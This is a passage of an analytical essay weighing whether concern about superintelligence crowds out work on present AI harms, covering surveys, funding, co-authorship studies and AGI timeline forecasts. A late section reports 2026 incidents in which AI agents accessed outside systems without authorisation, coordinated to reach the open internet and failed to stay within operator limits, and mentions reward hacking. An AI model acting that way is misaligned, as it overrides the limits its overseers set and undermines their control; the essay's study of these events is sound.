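One result fits the distraction objection. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller, by 0.42 points out of ten. The p-value, adjusted for multiple testing, was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and an unadjusted 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if all 69 effects were zero.

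The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger. But the unadjusted p-value in that experiment (0.45) implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the data are still compatible with a fall of up to roughly 0.2 points. The questionnaires also differed, in that participants in the second experiment each rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated all the statements.

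The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes made a more careful claim that is closer to what the experiments found. She told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiments also measured how participants rated AI risks, whereas most critics worry about how limited time and attention are divided. A participant can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but a legislator can't spend the same hour on both, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The participants read five headlines once, while people who follow the news have read such headlines for years. The results also don't show how a foundation's trustees or a minister's advisers respond. The experiments are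 good evidence that worrying about one AI danger doesn't push out worry about another, but only weak evidence about budgets and agendas.

Extinction may not compete strongly for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about it have failed to produce sustained public pressure for regulation. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between an extinction scenario and their own lives. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more if the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits Baum's advice that campaigners should start with near-term issues. It also suggests that people who care most about superintelligence have more to gain than to fear from public concern about present harms.

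### Lawmakers and summits

Government decisions in 2023 offer evidence both that the two agendas compete and that they don't. In October, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included measures on powerful future models but also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts resources and legislative attention away from existing harms, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

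The British government held its AI Safety Summit a few days later, and its agenda looked more like the one critics feared. Three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects connected to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable, provided the others do their share.

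The clearest case of one concern displacing another came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, the institute would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. This was an explicit choice about how to use a limited staff, and an AI ethics researcher could fairly count it as a loss. However, the announcement's examples of serious risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Criminals already use AI for some of these, so research on bias lost out mostly to other concerns about present and near-future systems, and much less to concerns about superintelligence.

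### Foundations and a laboratory's computers

The Ford Foundation's grants to two of the best-known critics of concern about extinction grew after 2023. If that concern took money away from work on present harms, grants to such critics should have shrunk.

| Recipient | 2021 grant | August 2023 grant | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | from $114,000 to about $443,000 |
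| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | from about $333,000 to $550,000 |

In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects and on AI in the public interest. In October 2025, a coalition of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, on giving people more say in how AI develops. By comparison, MIRI expected to spend roughly $7.1 million in 2025.

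These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but they don't show whether grants would have grown faster without the talk of extinction, because interest in AI of every kind rose after ChatGPT came out. A few well-known organisations may also have done better than obscure ones. Most of the money came from foundations that were never likely to fund research on superintelligence, which supports Krakovna's view that the two fields attract different donors.

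Competition is easier to find within a single fund. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of long-term safety research, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical work, including research on adversarial attacks on language models and more theoretical projects. Funding one proposal left less money for the others, even though Open Philanthropy wanted both kinds of research.

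A laboratory also has to divide a single budget, and OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about part of its own. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Because that amount was fixed and OpenAI was growing quickly, the work's share of the total would shrink. If OpenAI's computing power quadrupled, the share would fall to 5%.

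Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

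In this case a long-term project lost resources to products, according to Leike, and there is no sign that it lost them to research on bias or robustness. The case gives some support to critics who think that companies only talk about superintelligence for show, because OpenAI got publicity for a commitment that it apparently didn't keep. But it also suggests that both safety agendas have a much larger competitor in commercial development. If so, researchers on either side may gain more by persuading a company to spend more on safety overall than by winning a bigger share of the existing safety budget.

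### Who works with whom

Two fields compete most directly for researchers who could work in either. But in the 6,442 papers that Roytburg and Miller studied, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Among authors with two or more papers, 1,233 wrote only on safety and 1,003 only on ethics. If these authors had chosen collaborators at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one community.

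Roytburg and Miller's claim that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the fields is less solid, and the underlying table concerns authors, not papers. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains.

But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so a few prolific people hold this co-authorship network together however it is divided. The connections were also fragile with either set of labels. Removing the 100 best-connected authors lowered the figure to 81.8% with the real labels and to 77.5% with the shuffled ones.

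Ethics researchers are also only loosely connected to each other. Chains of up to five co-author steps link 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, slightly fewer than the 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, and well below the 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. If the labels were assigned at random, such chains would link 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what 3,555 ethics and safety papers say about the other field, and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged. Of the rest, 32 openly attacked the other field, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without joining them, and 59 tried to connect the fields' problems. Ethics papers made 26 of the attacks, a rate more than four times that of safety papers, which made six. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety, 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics, and most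 references on both sides were superficial, so the lower rate of attacks from safety papers doesn't mean that safety researchers read ethics research more keenly.

The asymmetry would make sense if ethics researchers see themselves as losing a contest for attention. It could equally reflect differences between disciplines, since critical theorists publish more direct attacks than engineers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, and they list its influence on such confrontation as an open question.

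Papers that connect the two fields mostly discuss values. About a quarter of the 59 dealt with learning rewards or preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. A typical connecting paper takes a method from safety, such as training a model on human preferences, and discusses whose preferences to use. None of the 59 dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, although 20% of the disengaged papers did. At that rate, about 12 of the connecting papers would have.

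That gap matters because safety measures can conflict even when money is no constraint. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research finding that some methods for making language models less toxic also bias them against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that a system is harder to train when it has to be both robust and private than when it has to be only one of these. Engineers who work on one requirement at a time can easily miss such conflicts, which may harm people the engineers did not have in mind.

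The categories depend on the scores from 1 to 4 that a language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper for engagement and for combination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of papers but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.5. Initially, κ between the human and machine scores was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, which is only moderate. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. This raised κ to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check, because the researchers had read the model's explanations.

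The check also included only 100 papers from the disengaged category. Even if all 100 belonged there, as many as 3% of the category, or about 100 papers, could be misplaced. That would make little difference to the conclusion that most papers ignore the other field, but it would matter a great deal for the small categories, which contain only 163 papers in total.

### Robustness and superintelligence in one category

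Both studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, and both count robustness engineers and superintelligence theorists as safety researchers. A researcher who moved from robustness to superintelligence would stay in the same group, so neither study can show whether long-term research draws people away from short-term research within safety.

*AI Safety for Everyone* gives a better view of that division, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh grouped safety papers by risk. The largest of their eight groups, on noise and outliers, is plainly short-term. The smallest, which they call "undesirable behavior", contains papers on corrigibility, self-modifying agents and how to contain a superintelligence. Long-term safety is therefore a small minority interest in the research they collected, and it shows little sign of crowding out work on ordinary reliability.

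The search method favours that result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2023 search left out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where long-term researchers publish much of their work. Some of their groups also mix the two agendas. The group for lack of control over AI systems, for example, includes both ordinary training on human feedback and the worry that a trained system might develop an optimiser with its own goals.

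A count of papers at one date also can't show whether one agenda is growing at the other's expense. A researcher would need to follow the same people and grants over several years to see whether money for superintelligence research came out of money for robustness or was new to the field. She would also have to decide how to classify projects that serve both agendas, such as research on reward hacking in language models. None of the studies described here does this, so the claim that long-term research deprives short-term safety research of people or money remains largely untested.

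## How soon much more capable AI may come, and what that does to the division

Long-term research is urgent if the systems it concerns will arrive before it is finished. A ten-year research programme begun in 2026 would end in 2036, which is too late if dangerously capable systems appear before then.

| Arrival | Programme begun in 2026 | Latest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Eight years late | 2018 |
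| 2042 | Six years to spare | 2032 |
| 2050 | Fourteen years to spare | 2040 |

All three dates are close to estimates that forecasters published in 2026. A funder who can't choose between them might give each the same probability. In that case, starting now leaves a one-in-three chance of finishing too late. Waiting until 2032 doesn't raise that chance, but waiting until 2033 doubles it. So a funder needs to know how likely the early dates are, as well as which date is most likely.

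The date also affects which research is worth doing. If the systems arrive in 2028, they will probably work much like today's, and only projects that produce results within two years can help. Someone who worries mainly about superintelligence then has a good reason to experiment on present models. If the systems arrive in 2050, today's techniques may be obsolete, and there is time for theory that doesn't depend on them. An early date therefore makes the long-term problem more urgent while pushing researchers towards short-term methods. MIRI instead responded to the prospect of early dates by trying to stop companies from building the systems at all.

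### What researchers expected in 2015–17

When researchers first argued over the two agendas, most available forecasts put human-level AI decades away. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040–2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

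Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected to the sample. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and were presumably keener on the idea than most. He expected other specialists to be more cautious, and they were. The median forecast was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists.

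For the best-known survey of the period, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined replies gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. Sarma and colleagues began their case for a continuum between the short-term and long-term agendas with the 45-year figure.

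From these results, someone who agreed with Ng could argue that 45 years was plenty of time, and someone who agreed with Russell could argue that a 10% chance within nine years was too high to ignore.

But the answers depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is logically almost the same question, and these respondents put even odds at 122 years away instead of 45. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at everything in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74. Citations and seniority made no clear difference, so it isn't obvious whose answer to prefer.

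Respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but language models could do so several years earlier. They also thought AI research would be among the last jobs to be automated, with median estimates between 80 and 124 years depending on region. In 2026, much of the argument is about whether AI will take over that job within a few years.

### Three forecasts of different things

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has repeated the survey three times. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest round, which went out in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the date for even odds has moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The two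 wordings still produce different dates, with the date for automating every occupation at 2098.

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his forecast for an "automated coder", an AI system good enough that the company that has it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His median was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Both had moved their dates more than a year earlier in the space of three months.

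The third forecast comes from a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert puts AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Condition | Median or even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
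| AI Futures Project | AI becomes worth more to a leading company than all its human software engineers | Progress is as fast as is technically feasible | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | Most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 (experts) |

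The first date is much earlier partly because the milestone is much easier. An automated coder might be hopeless at law or medicine. Of the other two dates, the AI Impacts one is eight years earlier, even though it is for doing every task, including physical ones, which should be harder than doing office work. Different people answered different questions, so the comparison mostly shows how imprecise these dates are.

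The conditions matter too. The median expert on the panel gives only an 80% chance that most panellists will ever agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do, there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

so the date for even odds without the condition falls somewhere between those years. The panel also gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 under the same condition, or about 20% without it. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but it suggests that someone who trusts the panel should still see a substantial chance that a ten-year programme begun today would have little time to spare.

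None of the three forecasts covers superintelligence, the main concern of long-term research. Using them to estimate when superintelligence will arrive requires a further assumption about how quickly it would follow the forecast advances. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them.

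There are also reasons to distrust each source. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable. That seems right, and is a reason not to plan around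 any single date.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supplies much of the evidence for the earliest dates. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give the same tasks to AI models and estimate how success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds on 80% of them.

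When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began answering questions on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year had therefore appeared in less than three weeks.

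The same model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. A simple curve shows how much depends on the level of reliability. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is roughly

1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b determines how fast success falls. With h at 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, b is about 0.84. The curve then gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task, but reaches 99% only for tasks of about four minutes. The last figure stretches the curve well beyond what the tests can support. Still, a hospital or an air traffic controller would care much more about the 99% figure than about the 50% one.

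METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because it has too few long ones. The tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear test of success, the kind AI does best. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo first assumed an 80% horizon of three years of work, then cut this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, his estimate of the current rate, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about mid-2029 and three years of work about six months later. Reaching either by mid-2028 would require faster doubling, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether that will happen.

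For that reason, the AI Futures Project added other methods in August 2026. The forecasters' favourite starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI doubles their speed now, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

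5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date in spring 2028. The weakest number is the present uplift. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at a factor of 4, but a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought its figures were too low because enthusiastic users had been less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, with the other numbers unchanged, gives spring 2030.

A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date to the other two, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs to all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs. They also compared *AI 2027* with events and found that AI had progressed at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 had apparently failed.

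By November, Kokotajlo expected the "intelligence explosion" to begin in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) links the new alarm to a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, as measured by well-specified tests, AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence, which it considered commercially sensitive. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

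### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the opposing view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They think AI can improve quickly on tests while the world changes slowly, because inventing a method, building a useful product and getting people to reorganise their work around it are separate steps.

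Narayanan and Kapoor use factories as their historical example. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor at first gained little, because the machines still stood where the old drive shafts had required. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Some knowledge also comes only from use. A company can't find out how its self-driving cars behave in rare situations without putting cars on the road, and it has to do that gradually. A model that passes the bar exam has shown that it knows some law, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

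They also doubt that control depends on solving value alignment first. Engineers already limit the damage from unreliable software by giving it no more access than it needs, monitoring it and adding fail-safes. If this view is right, people will have decades to adapt, and ordinary safety work will be most of what they need. The division between the agendas would then matter much less, though for a different reason from the one defenders of the shared aim give.

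Those who expect rapid change reasonably reply that AI companies are the first users of their own systems, so a laboratory that automates its research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt anything. Coding tools have also spread quickly. The annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passed $2.5 billion about nine months after its release. But revenue is only evidence that people are buying a tool, not of how much more they get done with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between METR's measured speed-up and the employees' own estimates.

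The two camps have tried to identify where they differ. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an exchange published in *Asterisk Magazine* in November 2025, the participants agreed that AI would continue to behave like a normal technology until far stronger general systems existed, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They disagreed about how likely companies were to do that soon.

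Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar split when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see results that outsiders don't, but they also work in the field where AI helps most, which may lead them to expect the same progress in other fields.

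### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and other developers accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reported in September. After these incidents, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

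In late September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after another incident. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its operators set. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he was open to slowing down, and his counterpart at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for a slower pace and outside evaluators.

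One can read the summer's events as ordinary engineering failures, similar to a series of industrial accidents that led to a factory inspection. OpenAI's testing procedures had gaps, and the agents got through them. The remedies are better isolation, less access and closer monitoring, which security engineers have recommended for years. Developers found the problems, stopped the runs and withheld a product.

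Others see an early loss of control. The researchers running OpenAI's test didn't know what its agents were doing, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano wrote in September of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November, Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. According to Mother Jones, most people who fear such outcomes still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

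The companies could still switch the systems off, as the pauses showed, which is evidence against the claim that people had already lost control. But another incident followed the first round of repairs, which suggests the problem was more than one badly configured test. It will be useful to see whether better isolation keeps working as models improve. If each new model gets around the last repair, it will become hard to defend the view that this is an engineering problem.

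Either way, the incidents mean that people who maintain current products now have to deal with a long-term problem. In 2015 Russell, Dewey and Tegmark classed stopping intruders and malware as short-term research, and containing a system that might itself be the attacker as long-term research. A security engineer at an AI company now has to do both. Much the same has happened with reward hacking, which experiments on current models have linked to wider misbehaviour.

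The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, and each pause makes that assumption a little less accurate. An automated coder could therefore arrive later than the forecasters predict even if they judged the technology correctly.

### How research agendas are organised now

Current agendas mostly don't divide the work by date. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, discuss bias and misinformation alongside human extinction and write that the choice between present and emerging risks is "not a question of either/or". They sort technical research by problem. Robustness, honesty, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities each have a heading that covers both present and later models. Only one heading, for failures that researchers have so far seen in theory or laboratory experiments,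 resembles the old long-term list.

Because the dates are uncertain, Bengio and colleagues propose tying safety requirements to AI capabilities. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 could both support such a rule, because they disagree only about when it will start to apply. Bengio and colleagues still think preparation should begin at once, since being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They ask large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

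*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which researchers drew up after a conference in Singapore, instead divides research by stage of a system's life: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, sorts risks by source into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects on society. Loss of control appears under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability.

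Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also sorts risks by cause: deliberate misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes by a system, and harms that arise from many people and systems interacting. It concentrates on the first two. DeepMind's researchers thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, so they favoured measures that engineers could apply to current models and deploy at short notice.

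That preference indirectly makes timelines matter again. DeepMind bases its plan on the assumptions that capability will grow without large jumps and that future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for experiments to be informative. The plan has little room for research that doesn't need a present-day model, such as MIRI's work on proofs about successors. Two researchers who both study misalignment may therefore still disagree about whether they can learn anything about the system they fear from tests they can run today. The one who thinks they can't will find it harder to persuade a funder who expects that system in two years, because a new theory would probably arrive too late. The same proposal would look much more reasonable to a funder who expects the system in 2050.
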